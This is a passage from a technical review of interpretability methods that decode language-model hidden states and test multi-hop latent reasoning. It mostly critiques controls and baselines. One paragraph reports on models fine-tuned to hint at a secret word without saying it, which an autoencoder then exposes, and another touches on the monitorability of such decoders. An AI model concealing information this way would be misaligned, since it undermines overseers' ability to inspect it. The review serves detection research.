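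The single-state reconstructions changed "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to a move to the Emirates Stadium in 2005, and the sister of Percy and Eric Snow to the sister of Michael and Joe Swan. In both cases, the inversion model recovered the kind of sentence and entity, but not the particular stadium or family.

Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama model and asked the same questions. With texts reconstructed from all tokens, the model averaged 64 percent, the same as the LatentQA decoder. With texts reconstructed from a single state, it averaged about 31 percent, against 38 for Patchscopes, but the gap varied widely by attribute. Inversion did better than Patchscopes on currencies (44 percent against 31) and much worse on constellations (5 against 28) and on the sport an athlete plays (49 against 73).

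Patchscopes had an advantage in this comparison because it got one attempt per target layer, while inversion got one in total. When both had a single attempt with the state from layer 15, the inverted text gave more correct answers on five of the six relations.

So a decoder could answer these questions by recovering the text and then using its own knowledge. The test can't show that a decoder does this, and an inversion model trained on millions of passages is better at recovering text than a bare prompt. The result also doesn't weaken claims about entity resolution, since a state carries the entity's identity if a model can recover the right name from it.

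### Invented people

To find out whose knowledge a description expresses, one can teach the inspected model facts that the decoder has never encountered. Li and colleagues built a dataset for this called PersonaQA. It contains 72 invented people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and 500 short biographies and interviews per person. There are three versions:

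| Version | Name | Country | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | cricket |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | skiing |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball |

In the original version of the dataset, a model can guess many of a person's attributes from their name. The shuffled version removes this clue by reassigning attributes among the people, and the fantasy version replaces both names and attributes with made-up words. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each version and ran it on "My name is" followed by a name. They then inserted its hidden states into prompts such as "The country of origin for x", using a decoder that had not been fine-tuned on this data.

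On the fantasy version, Patchscopes and LatentQA both scored 0.00 on all six attributes. The inspected model had learned the facts reasonably well. When Li and colleagues asked it directly, its accuracy ranged from 50 percent for board games to 92 percent for music genres.

In the shuffled version, the LatentQA decoder named the country the inspected model had learned only 3 percent of the time. But the same kind of output matched the original, unshuffled country 94 percent of the time. The decoder had apparently recovered the name from the hidden states and picked a country that suited the name.

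Patchscopes did better on two shuffled attributes, scoring 24 percent on sports and 27 percent on board games. To see how much of this was luck, Li and colleagues asked a text-only model the question once for each target layer, with a different random seed each time, and counted a success if any answer was right. The text-only model scored 19 percent on both attributes. Trying every target layer therefore accounts for most of the apparent success, at least where the list of plausible answers is short.

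The score of 0.00 on the fantasy version has more than one possible explanation. The decoder would have had to write "Zephyrball", a word it had never seen, from one or a few vectors. The experiments on repeating words and names from a single state suggest that models can reproduce a word this way mainly when they already know it, so the decoder may have lacked the vocabulary as well as the facts. Alternatively, the states may have contained little information about the attributes, since completing "My name is" requires none of them. On a related fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the layer 15 states got only 18 to 38 percent right.

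The shuffled version avoids the vocabulary problem because its attributes are real words, and the decoders also scored at or near chance on it. I find that result more convincing than the scores of zero.

For the last test, the researchers taught the decoder about the fantasy world too, using an enlarged dataset of 200 people. The inspected model learned about all of them, while the decoder learned about 160 and had to describe the other 40. Patchscopes now scored about 35 percent on average and LatentQA 24 percent. The decoder appears to read the hidden states successfully now that it has the right words.

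Then Li and colleagues used the informed decoder on an ordinary Llama model that had no information about these people. A decoder that reported only what the states contained would have scored zero. Patchscopes averaged 37 percent, ranging from 24 to 50 percent depending on the attribute, and LatentQA averaged 27 percent. Removing the inspected model's knowledge did not lower the scores, so the earlier scores are no evidence that the decoder was getting that knowledge from the hidden states.

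Guessing could explain part of these scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes had one attempt per layer. Guessing is less likely to explain LatentQA's scores, since it had only one attempt, unless some answers were much more common than others. But whether the decoder guessed or used knowledge about the person from its own weights, its answer did not come from the inspected model.

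### What carries over when both models are the same

The PersonaQA tests pair two models with different knowledge, so some of their conclusions don't apply to strict self-decoding, where the inspected model and the decoder have the same weights. The informed decoder attributed facts to the ordinary Llama that Llama had never learned, but a model decoding its own states can't make this error. It also can't fail because the decoder lacks a fact or word that the inspected model has. When GPT-J decodes one of its own states as a currency or a CEO, the fact is one that GPT-J has learned.

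What remains open is whether the model retrieved the fact in the first run or only in the second. An appendix by Li and colleagues bears directly on this, although they present it as a further test of mismatched knowledge. They used the description prompt, inserted each state at the layer it came from, and scored the output against the shuffled attributes. The table shows the share of outputs that contained the right attribute, averaged over the six:

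| Inspected model | Decoder | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| fine-tuned | original | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| original | original | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The top row shows strict self-decoding. Accuracy is 31 percent at layer 1 and never gets much higher. This suggests that the state at layer 1 carries enough of the name to tell the 72 people apart, and that the fine-tuned model retrieves the attribute in the 31 layers above the insertion point. This is the Spain and Madrid problem within a single model. A single layer is unlikely to have already retrieved a person's country, food and board game, and accuracy should have climbed if later layers had been adding these facts to the state. The fall after layer 7 resembles the effect of placeholder contamination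 in the experiments on famous names.

One combination is missing from the table, the original model read by the fine-tuned decoder. It would show directly whether the decoder's knowledge is sufficient on its own. (The accompanying text names this combination but seems to describe the reverse one.)

The LatentQA decoder is also sensitive to the wording of the target prompt. Li and colleagues took states from a fragment about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin and added to the question that the official currency must be the shekel. The decoder answered that it was the shekel. When they suggested the forint more tentatively, the decoder gave the New Zealand dollar instead. Even a neutral rewording of the question lowered accuracy on one relation by as much as 60 percent. A description therefore depends on the state, the decoder's weights and the wording of the prompt, none of which can be seen in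 the description.

### Purple broccoli

A hidden state can conflict with the decoder's knowledge, even when both runs use the same model, if the source text gives an entity an unusual attribute. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used source prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They copied the hidden states of "broccoli" into the question "The color of x is green or purple?", and the model answered "green".

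They built a dataset of such cases from everyday objects and the colors that most often occur with them in a large sample of web text. A case counts as biased if the model clearly prefers the more common color without context. The source prompt always gives the second most common color, and they measured how often the decoded answer names it. They asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option.

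Across four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B), this measure was 18.84 percent lower on average for biased cases than for unbiased ones, with gaps ranging from 11.84 to 28.47 percent. On the biased cases, the models named the color given in the context 23 to 48 percent of the time. Each question offers two colors, so random guessing would name the correct one 50 percent of the time.

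Gong and colleagues conclude that the decoder's associations override what the state encodes. That conclusion requires the state to encode "purple". Attention can carry "purple" to the tokens of "broccoli", but the model can answer correctly in ordinary use without this, because later tokens can also attend directly to "purple" in the text. For some of the failures, the state may therefore have lacked the color. The researchers reduce this risk by choosing a layer where the logit lens favors the color from the context and where changing the state along a trained color direction still affects the answer.

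The result matters for attributes because the standard tests use only facts that agree with the model's general knowledge. A decoder that always gave the most common answer for the entity would do well on "the currency of Spain" but fail on purple broccoli. The absence from a description of a detail given in the context is also poor evidence that the hidden state lacks it.

### Subtracting what the model would have answered anyway

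Gong and colleagues also propose a correction, which they call BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration). It runs two prompts side by side. In the target prompt $T$, the inserted state stands in place of x. In the contrast prompt $T^*$, the ordinary word "broccoli" stands there, so the answer reflects only what the model normally associates with broccoli. If $l$ is the vector of scores for the next token, the corrected probabilities are

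$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, l(T) - \alpha\, l(T^*)\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. An example with invented scores shows the effect. The probabilities take only the two colors into account:

| | Green | Purple | Probability of purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted state, $l(T)$ | 3.0 | 2.2 | 31% |
| The word "broccoli", $l(T^*)$ | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Corrected, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.0 | 3.4 | 80% |

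With the inserted state, the model still prefers green, but by 0.8 instead of the usual 3.0. The correction treats this shift of 2.2 as the state's contribution and adds it again, multiplied by $\alpha$. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.36 makes purple the more likely answer here.

The relevancy score of Chen and colleagues uses the ordinary placeholder as its baseline. BALOR's baseline instead contains the entity's name, so it removes everything that follows from the name alone. This makes it the better baseline for testing whether a state holds more than its entity's identity.

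On the color task, the correction raised the share of answers that match the context from 23 to 56 percent for Llama 3 8B, and from 48 to 73 percent for Qwen3 4B. The other two models gained 12 and 33 percentage points. The paper describes its best gain as a relative improvement of 33 percent, but the share for Llama 3 8B more than doubled. On a task about the country or religion of a named person, which is closer to the subject of entities, Llama 3 8B went from 10 to 40 percent.

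The gains varied. On a gender task with worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B reached 38 percent with the correction but 82 percent with an instruction to use only internal evidence. The more stable version of the correction appends the same generated token to both prompts at each step. If each prompt continues with its own tokens, the texts diverge and the subtraction compares different things.

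A more serious limit is that the main experiments use only biased cases, so the right answer is always the one the model does *not* prefer. A method that reversed the model's preference would get a perfect score. BALOR can do something close to this when a state carries no information about color. Suppose both colors score 2.0 when such a state is inserted. With the same contrast prompt as above, the corrected scores are 0.0 for green and 3.0 for purple, which gives purple a probability of 95 percent even though the state contains no evidence for either color.

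The obvious check would be to try the prompt "Here is a green broccoli". If the correction recovers what the state contains, it should return "green" as reliably as it returns "purple" for the other prompt. The method also requires knowing the word at the inspected position, so it can be applied to a known name but not to a state that represents something nobody has identified.

### Can training teach a decoder to read?

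Weak decoders could explain the poor results on PersonaQA. Patchscopes relies on a prompt, and LatentQA's training data is mostly conversations in which the assistant follows a system prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the tokens before or after the inserted states. They call these decoders activation oracles.

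The oracle adds each vector $v$ to the placeholder's state $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This keeps states from different layers on the same scale. In about 60 percent of the training examples, the activation oracle has to produce the surrounding tokens, so the training explicitly rewards recovering text. The oracle should therefore be good at recovering text, which is the ability that makes the standard attribute tests uninformative. Only a test in which the text lacks the answer can show whether the oracle does more.

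Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test with their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA data, which covered 100 people. They trained the oracle only on states of the original model, then applied it without further training to a copy they had fine-tuned on the invented biographies. The source prompt contained only "My name is" and the name. For the open models, accuracy was about 5 percent with an untrained decoder and about 14 percent with the fully trained oracle. An oracle for the closed model Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, but the choice of training data made no measurable difference for that model.

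Since the oracle never had access to the fine-tuned facts and the names give no clue, any accuracy above chance must come from the hidden states. Some guesses will be right, because the range of real foods and sports is limited and the most popular ones recur. Karvonen and colleagues say that often only three to five people share an attribute, so giving the same answer every time would usually score low. A better baseline than the untrained decoder would be the same oracle reading the original model's states for the same names. Still, the rise to 14 percent is probably real, and it contradicts the strongest interpretation of the earlier zeros, that decoders can only report their own knowledge.

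The effect is also small. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of the same questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the facts the models could recall. Part of the reason may be that the models learned the facts in a narrow form. When Karvonen and colleagues turned the questions into yes-or-no form, the models were right only about 55 percent of the time. The oracles also often guess wrong, and because nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty, a wrong guess reads the same as a correct answer.

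For understanding how the model processes names, the depth of the states matters more than the overall score. The test used states from halfway through the inspected model and from all tokens of the prompt. Accuracy was lower with only the last token of the name. On classification tasks, the oracles did much worse with states from the first tenth of the layers, where the model seems to resolve many names. The oracles weren't trained on states from layers that early, so their poor performance is little evidence of what those layers contain. The test result supports the view that the middle layers contain attributes, but doesn't settle whether the early layers do.

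*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) repeats the warning about recovered text, arguing that an oracle that reconstructs the surrounding text and answers from that can match a hypothetical one that truly reads the states, which makes both hard to evaluate. It also finds faults in the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task, and proposes a better conversational dataset, input from several layers and stronger insertion.

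### Descriptions that must reconstruct the state

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no questions or labeled answers. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description $d$ of a hidden state $h$. A second model, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and has to predict the state. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert h - R(d) \rVert^2$$

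for both models together. A verbalizer that ignored the state and described a typical entity would score badly, because the reconstructor could not tell one state from another. The method thus builds in a check that Patchscopes lacks.

The check tests whether the description identifies the state, but a description can do that while making false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites two findings that illustrate this difference. Chalnev found that descriptions from a decoder trained in a similar way identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet linear probes classified the same states better. Anurin found that the publicly released autoencoders largely summarize the input and rely heavily on quotations that don't appear in it.

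An invented quotation may even help with reconstruction. If a state comes from a news report about a princess, a made-up sentence in that style could lead the reconstructor to roughly the right vector. This would fit the finding by Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, that as training goes on, the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behavior and also introduce more unsupported detail.

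Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also report that the descriptions often contain significant hallucinations. They added a short final training phase in which a language model judges the claims, rewarding true ones and penalizing false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims against the text, so the correction is weakest for facts that don't appear in the input, which are the facts that attribute recall involves.

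Bazzani and Mossing also provide the best evidence that such descriptions can add information beyond the text. They asked Qwen3 8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own hidden states than when given the text. These are properties of a text's author, not facts about a named entity, and the states come from layer 24 of 36. However, the method passes a comparison with text alone that Patchscopes and LatentQA failed.

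Comparing two models can also remove what a decoder could have guessed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They subtracted the original model's state from the fine-tuned model's state, which removes whatever both models represent about the input, and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Applying this subtraction to PersonaQA would remove much of what a decoder can infer from the name and leave mainly what the fine-tuning added.

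### Controls for a sound experiment

Four controls, used together, would resolve most of these ambiguities. The table applies them to the claim that a hidden state contains the country a person comes from.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched prompt | Runs the target prompt without the inserted state, once with the placeholder and once with the person's name | Whether the prompt or the name alone produces the answer |
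| Text-only baseline | Gives the decoder the source text and the question | Whether the state adds anything to the text |
| Ignorant decoder | Teaches the fact to the inspected model only | Whether the decoder supplies the fact itself |
| Contradicting context | States an unusual country in the source text | Whether the description follows the state or the common association |

Every baseline needs the same number of attempts as the method being tested, because trying all target layers can raise a text-only model's score from almost nothing to 19 percent. A control decoder that lacks the fact should still have the vocabulary to express it, so shuffling real attributes among entities is preferable to inventing new ones.

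Using a decoder that lacks the fact also requires two slightly different models, so it isn't strict self-decoding. A model is similar enough to its fine-tuned copy to read the copy's states, as the activation oracles did, but unrelated models are too different. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's states, its accuracy on the six relations was between 0 and 20 percent, and such a failure doesn't show which model contains the fact.

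A context that contradicts the common association needs a matching one that agrees with it. Otherwise, a decoder that always names the less likely country would appear to read the hidden state perfectly.

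## Can entities that are described but not named be decoded too?

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", a model needs two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he was married to Ono. Researchers call each fact a hop, so this is a two-hop query. Lennon is the *bridge entity* that connects the two facts, and the text refers to him without naming him.

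Decoding "John Lennon" from a hidden state here would seem to show more than decoding a named entity can, because no part of Lennon's name occurs in the query. When a model decodes "Diana, Princess of Wales", it may only be reproducing tokens it has read. But Lennon is also an attribute of the song, the object in the triple (Imagine, performer, John Lennon), so the problem of Spain and Madrid arises again. A state that identifies only the song may be enough for the model to produce "John Lennon" during the second run.

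In English word order, "spouse" and "performer" both come before "Imagine", so the state at the last token of the title can draw on the song and both relations. The architecture allows the model to work out the complete answer at that token, at the final "is", or partly at each.

### John Lennon at the end of "Imagine"

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed the queries it could answer by a shortcut. For the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", one check leaves out the song ("The spouse of the performer is"), which catches a model that just names a famous spouse. The other leaves out the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), which catches a direct association between the song and Ono. They dropped the query if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either.

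They drew two groups of queries per model from the rest. In the first, the model completes the full query and its first hop correctly. In the second, it completes each hop correctly when tested separately but fails on the full query. Each group contains between 172 and 656 queries.

They used the version of the description prompt that repeats each name. They inserted every state at every target layer, sampled three texts each time, and counted a success if any text described the entity they were looking for. A state from a 32-layer model therefore gets 96 attempts, and a query gets about 3,000. The table shows the results for correctly answered queries, with the average layer of the first success in parentheses.

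| Model (layers) | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |

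The running example in the column heads stands for all queries. When failed queries are included, the share in the first column ranges from 41 to 78 percent. Decoding first succeeds between 14 and 34 percent of the way through the model. This range overlaps with the range for names but extends to much later layers. The answer appears later, at the final token.

For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers resolve the performer to Lennon at the end of the title, middle layers move this information to the final token, and later layers retrieve his spouse. To check the middle step, they blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is" in windows of seven layers and recorded whether the answer changed. Either this test or at least one of two decoding tests indicated a transfer in 78 to 97 percent of the correctly answered queries. Because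 this range combines all three tests, it doesn't show how often blocking attention alone changed the answer.

The averages fit this sequence, but they cover different queries. In LLaMA 2 13B, the answer (Ono, for example) is decodable at "is" in 71 percent of cases, and the bridge entity (Lennon) is decodable at "Imagine" in 49 percent. So in at least 22 percent of cases, the answer is decodable but the bridge entity is not decodable at any layer of the title's last token. Either the decoding missed the bridge entity or the model reached the answer another way. At the final token, the answer becomes decodable at an earlier layer on average than the bridge entity in three of the six models. This is compatible with the proposed sequence, in which the model has already identified the bridge entity at another token, but it makes the bridge entity's later appearance at "is" hard to explain as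 a step toward the answer.

### Would the title alone have been enough?

A model describing the song might well write "Imagine is a song by John Lennon". This fits the description prompt and names the bridge entity, whether or not the query mentions a performer. Biran and colleagues give no rule for distinguishing a description of Lennon from a description of the song that mentions him. They also didn't decode the bare name "Imagine" for comparison. Their check with "The spouse of Imagine is" tests which answer the model gives, not what can be decoded from its hidden state.

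Without that comparison to the bare title, we can't treat the 41 to 78 percent as the rate at which models resolve a description to the person it refers to. It shows only that the model can produce Lennon from the state at the end of the title, with further computation. If the bare title does equally well, the result is another case of decoding an attribute from a name, as with GPT-J, and layer 7.7 is where the song becomes recognizable. The rate would then not be evidence that the model had processed "the performer of".

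The bare title would still be an imperfect baseline, because "Imagine" is also an ordinary verb and the words "the performer of" might help only by marking it as a song. A better comparison keeps the song recognizable but changes the relation, as in "the release year of Imagine". If Lennon is decoded less often from that phrase, the performer relation must have contributed to decoding him.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, ran a test of this kind, though with the logit lens. Their example is "the singer of 'Superstition'", which refers to Stevie Wonder. At the last token of the description, they computed

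$$\mathrm{EntRec}_\ell = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U\big)_{t}$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $t$ the first token of the bridge entity's name. They then changed either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") and checked whether the original description gave Stevie Wonder the higher score. By chance, it would do so half the time.

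Across 45,595 prompts, the bridge entity scored higher with the original prompt than with a different song in 71, 72 and 78 percent of cases for the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each at its best layer. Compared with the version with a different relation, the figures were 63, 64 and 76 percent. The relation therefore contributes to the score, though not much in the two smaller models, and a good deal of the score apparently comes from the title. The effect also varies by topic. In the largest model, changing the relation lowered the score more than 80 percent of the time for 38 of 52 types of query, at the best layer for each.

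For the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect of the relation peaks at layer 20, whereas Biran and colleagues first decoded the bridge entity at layer 8.9 of the same model. The lens works badly in early layers, so the peak doesn't show at which layer the step happens. The results are still consistent with the idea that the early successes could come from the title and that the relation matters mostly later.

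Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) object in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that Biran and colleagues overlook shortcuts from the first entity to the last. Many texts mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model could associate the two without going through Lennon. The check with "The spouse of Imagine is" catches some of these cases, but an association might take effect only in the full query. Yang and colleagues kept only the 7,232 queries whose first and last entities never occur together in any of 4.8 billion documents.

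GPT-4o answered 84.5 percent of these correctly when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7 percent when it was a year, counting only queries for which it had both facts. The models in that test date from 2024. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, newer ones can answer even three-hop questions about natural facts without writing out the steps. So models can combine facts internally, at least for some kinds of bridge entity.

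Yang and colleagues also repeated the decoding experiment on Mistral 7B and found that countries could be decoded more often than years. They interpret this as evidence of a link between decodability and success. The missing baseline matters here too, because the same contrast could appear with bare names. Many of the country queries start from a university, and a short description of a university will often mention its country, while a short description of a person may well leave out the year of birth.

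### Repairing wrong answers

If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact about his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with *back-patching*. They ran the query once and saved a hidden state from a later layer. They then ran the same query again and inserted that state at an earlier layer of the same token, so that it passed through some of the layers a second time.

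Back-patching at the end of "Imagine" corrected 32 to 66 percent of the queries that the models had answered incorrectly, and back-patching at the final token corrected 36 to 62 percent. A query counts as corrected if any combination of an earlier and a later layer works. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations and the 80-layer model has 3,160, and the researchers found the successful ones by comparing the output with the known answer. They acknowledge that the method is not practical as it stands.

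All correctly answered queries stayed correct, but this means little, because a query counts as correct if just one of hundreds of combinations preserves the answer. A more informative control would insert a state from an unrelated query, or count how often back-patching produces another musician's spouse. In a failed query, "Yoko Ono" may already have been the second or third most likely answer, and many kinds of disturbance could then make it the most likely.

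The evidence that models resolve the bridge entity later in failed queries is also mixed. The entity first appears at a later layer in failed queries than in correct ones for four of the six models, but at an earlier layer for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Back-patching reverses many of these failures without new facts or text, which is consistent with the model running out of layers but doesn't establish it.

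Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tried a different repair earlier in 2024. Applied to the running example, their method takes the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and inserts it at the end of "The spouse of". Neither phrase can attend to the other, so the inserted state has to represent the performer. They tested Vicuna 13B on 46 queries, each combining two facts that the model could complete separately. The model answered 19.57 percent of the queries correctly in plain generation, 35.71 percent when told to think step by step, and 50 percent with the inserted state.

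A query counts toward the 50 percent if any of 1,600 pairs of source and target layers gives the correct answer, so the researchers in effect chose the best pair for each query after seeing the results. The other conditions had one attempt per query. Step-by-step prompting was also limited to 20 tokens of output, hardly enough for two steps and an answer. Its score doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 46, so it presumably covers fewer queries. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept rather than a competitor to written reasoning.

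A hidden state from a description can sometimes take the place of a name, which is interesting for the question of reference. But association could also explain this. If the inserted state represented only the song mentioned in the description, "The spouse of" followed by that state might still lead to Yoko Ono. Inserting the state of the song's title alone would show how often that happens.

### A bridge entity that the model doesn't use

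A model can also carry a decodable bridge entity that has no effect on its answer. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, studied queries such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. With the Jacobian lens, they could read the state or country at the city's token from as early as layer 7. To find out whether the model uses it, they replaced the direction for the old entity with that for a new one:

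$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\, d_o + s\,|h \cdot d_o|\, d_n$$

Here $d_o$ is the direction for "Texas", $d_n$ the direction for "California", and $s$ the strength of the edit. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. This edit at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across the queries tested, such swaps could redirect the answer 92 to 98 percent of the time. The bridge entity was also readable at the final token, but the model didn't use it there.

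The same contrast appears in Qwen2.5-7B. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave the model three worked examples and then asked for the capital of a city's country. Replacing only the part of the city's hidden state that encodes the country changed the answer to the new country's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing random directions did. At the final token, a probe identified the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the entire hidden state there had no effect.

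Biran and colleagues found Lennon at the final token in 25 to 75 percent of cases and took this as a sign that the information had arrived where the model needs it. These two experiments make that inference look weak. The end of the named entity, which Biran and colleagues examined first, seems to be the location that matters.

However, swapping the bridge entity doesn't replace the missing baseline, because a hidden state that represents Dallas may encode Texas whatever the query asks, just as the hidden state for a song may encode its performer. The experiments show that the model uses this information, but not whether it would be encoded without the words "the state containing". In the running example, the swap would replace Lennon with Paul McCartney at the end of "Imagine" to see whether the model names McCartney's wife.

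In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that models answer some two-hop queries through a detectable intermediate entity and others directly, with no detectable trace of it. Models mostly take the direct route when a roughly constant shift in the embedding space leads from the first entity to the answer. Failing to find Lennon in a correctly answered query may therefore be a true negative, and an average over many types of query probably mixes both routes.

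### When the answer appears first

Longer queries are harder to reconcile with the idea of a fixed sequence. A four-hop version of the running example is "The capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of Imagine was born is", which leads from the song to Lennon, Ono, Japan and Tokyo. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on such queries from MQuAKE, a dataset with up to four hops. It uses Biran and colleagues' procedure, and its main results cover queries for which the model answered the full question and every single hop correctly.

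The table compares the average first layer at which the first bridge entity (Lennon) can be decoded at the last subject token with the average for the answer (Tokyo) at the last query token. The filtered rows include only the 10 percent of generated texts most similar to the query.

| Model and outputs | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, all | 4.61 / 10.11 | 4.08 / 4.64 | 5.61 / 4.24 |
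| Llama 3 8B, filtered | 5.43 / 11.53 | 4.67 / 7.44 | 5.88 / 5.10 |
| GPT-J, all | 4.35 / 8.38 | 3.60 / 5.05 | 5.37 / 9.47 |
| GPT-J, filtered | 4.91 / 9.52 | 4.41 / 6.54 | 4.58 / 11.57 |

On average, the answer is decodable before the first bridge entity only in four-hop queries on Llama 3. This order is the inversion in the paper's title. The difference shrinks to 5.76 against 5.93 under another filter, which removes the least similar 90 percent of texts across the whole dataset.

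The result is stronger for individual queries. Where both entities were decodable in Llama 3, the answer became decodable first in 37 percent of two-hop, 46 percent of three-hop and 70 percent of four-hop queries. The two-hop figure matters most for Biran and colleagues, whose queries all have two hops. Evidently, the average can match their sequence even when many individual queries don't.

The paper explains the inversion by a process it calls probabilistic recall and extraction, which extends an account that Geva and colleagues proposed for single facts. The early layers recall many facts related to the query at once, and attention in later layers selects the relevant ones. Recall takes place at each token as its state passes through the layers, but the accumulated text also guides it. At the end of the long query, the words "capital", "spouse" and "Imagine" together might bring up Tokyo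 before the model has identified anyone. The probability of the answer $e_n$ is then a sum over routes $\pi$ that the computation could take:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

A model can reach the answer hop by hop or recall it directly. To test whether early recall at the final tokens affects the answer, the researchers added noise to the subject's embedding, copied single activations from this damaged run into a normal one, and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. Damaging the early layers at the final tokens lowered that probability more than damaging the subject's token did in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3.

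The case for the explanation is weaker because the two kinds of evidence come from different models. The inversion appears in the averages for Llama 3, which depends little on early states at the end of the query. It does not appear in the averages for GPT-J, which does depend on those states.

A simpler explanation for the early answers is guessing. Text decoded from shallow layers can include a common country or city that happens to be correct, and many attempts per state make such a match more likely, as they did for attributes.

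The unfiltered results show a sign of this. In two-hop queries at GPT-J's last subject token, the answer first appears at layer 3.81 on average, the bridge entity at 4.35 and the subject at 4.83. In the running example, the model would find Ono first, then Lennon, then the song named in the text, but it can hardly look up a song's performer before identifying the song. With the per-query filter, the three averages are within a tenth of a layer of one another, so much of the original order must have come from the discarded texts.

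The filters may not remove the right texts, though. They rank texts by similarity to the query, and a lucky guess such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" closely resembles a question about a capital. Scoring each text against the answer to a different query of the same kind would estimate the rate of lucky guesses. Another option is to count an answer only if it appears at several neighboring layers.

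### What the order of layers can settle

In a normal forward pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text. If the final token already holds the answer at layer 4, that answer must have been computed from layer 3 or below, so a representation of Lennon that forms at "Imagine" in layer 6 could not have contributed to it. A genuine inversion would therefore rule out the step-by-step account for that query, at least in its strict form.

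Establishing one requires showing that the bridge entity is absent from the earlier layers and that the answer is present before the second run begins. Knowing the first layer at which each can be decoded doesn't establish either. The method often fails to find the bridge entity at any layer of the subject, even in queries that the model answers correctly, so a failure to decode it doesn't show that it is absent. The answer could also be computed during the second run. If a state from layer 4 contains "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" but neither hop has been carried out, the second run could still carry out both and produce "Yoko Ono".

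The expected order, with Lennon first and Ono later, is just as ambiguous. A step-by-step computation would produce it, but so would direct association with Ono if Lennon were a well-known attribute of the song, available as soon as the model recognizes the title. The two names also differ in how easily a model produces them, which can shift either one by several layers.

Changing the bridge entity at successive layers gives better evidence about the order. In the Dallas query, replacing Texas with California at layer 21 of 34 still changed Gemma's answer, so the answer was not yet fixed as Austin, whatever text one might decode from the final token at earlier layers.

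## What does this imply about where factual recall happens?

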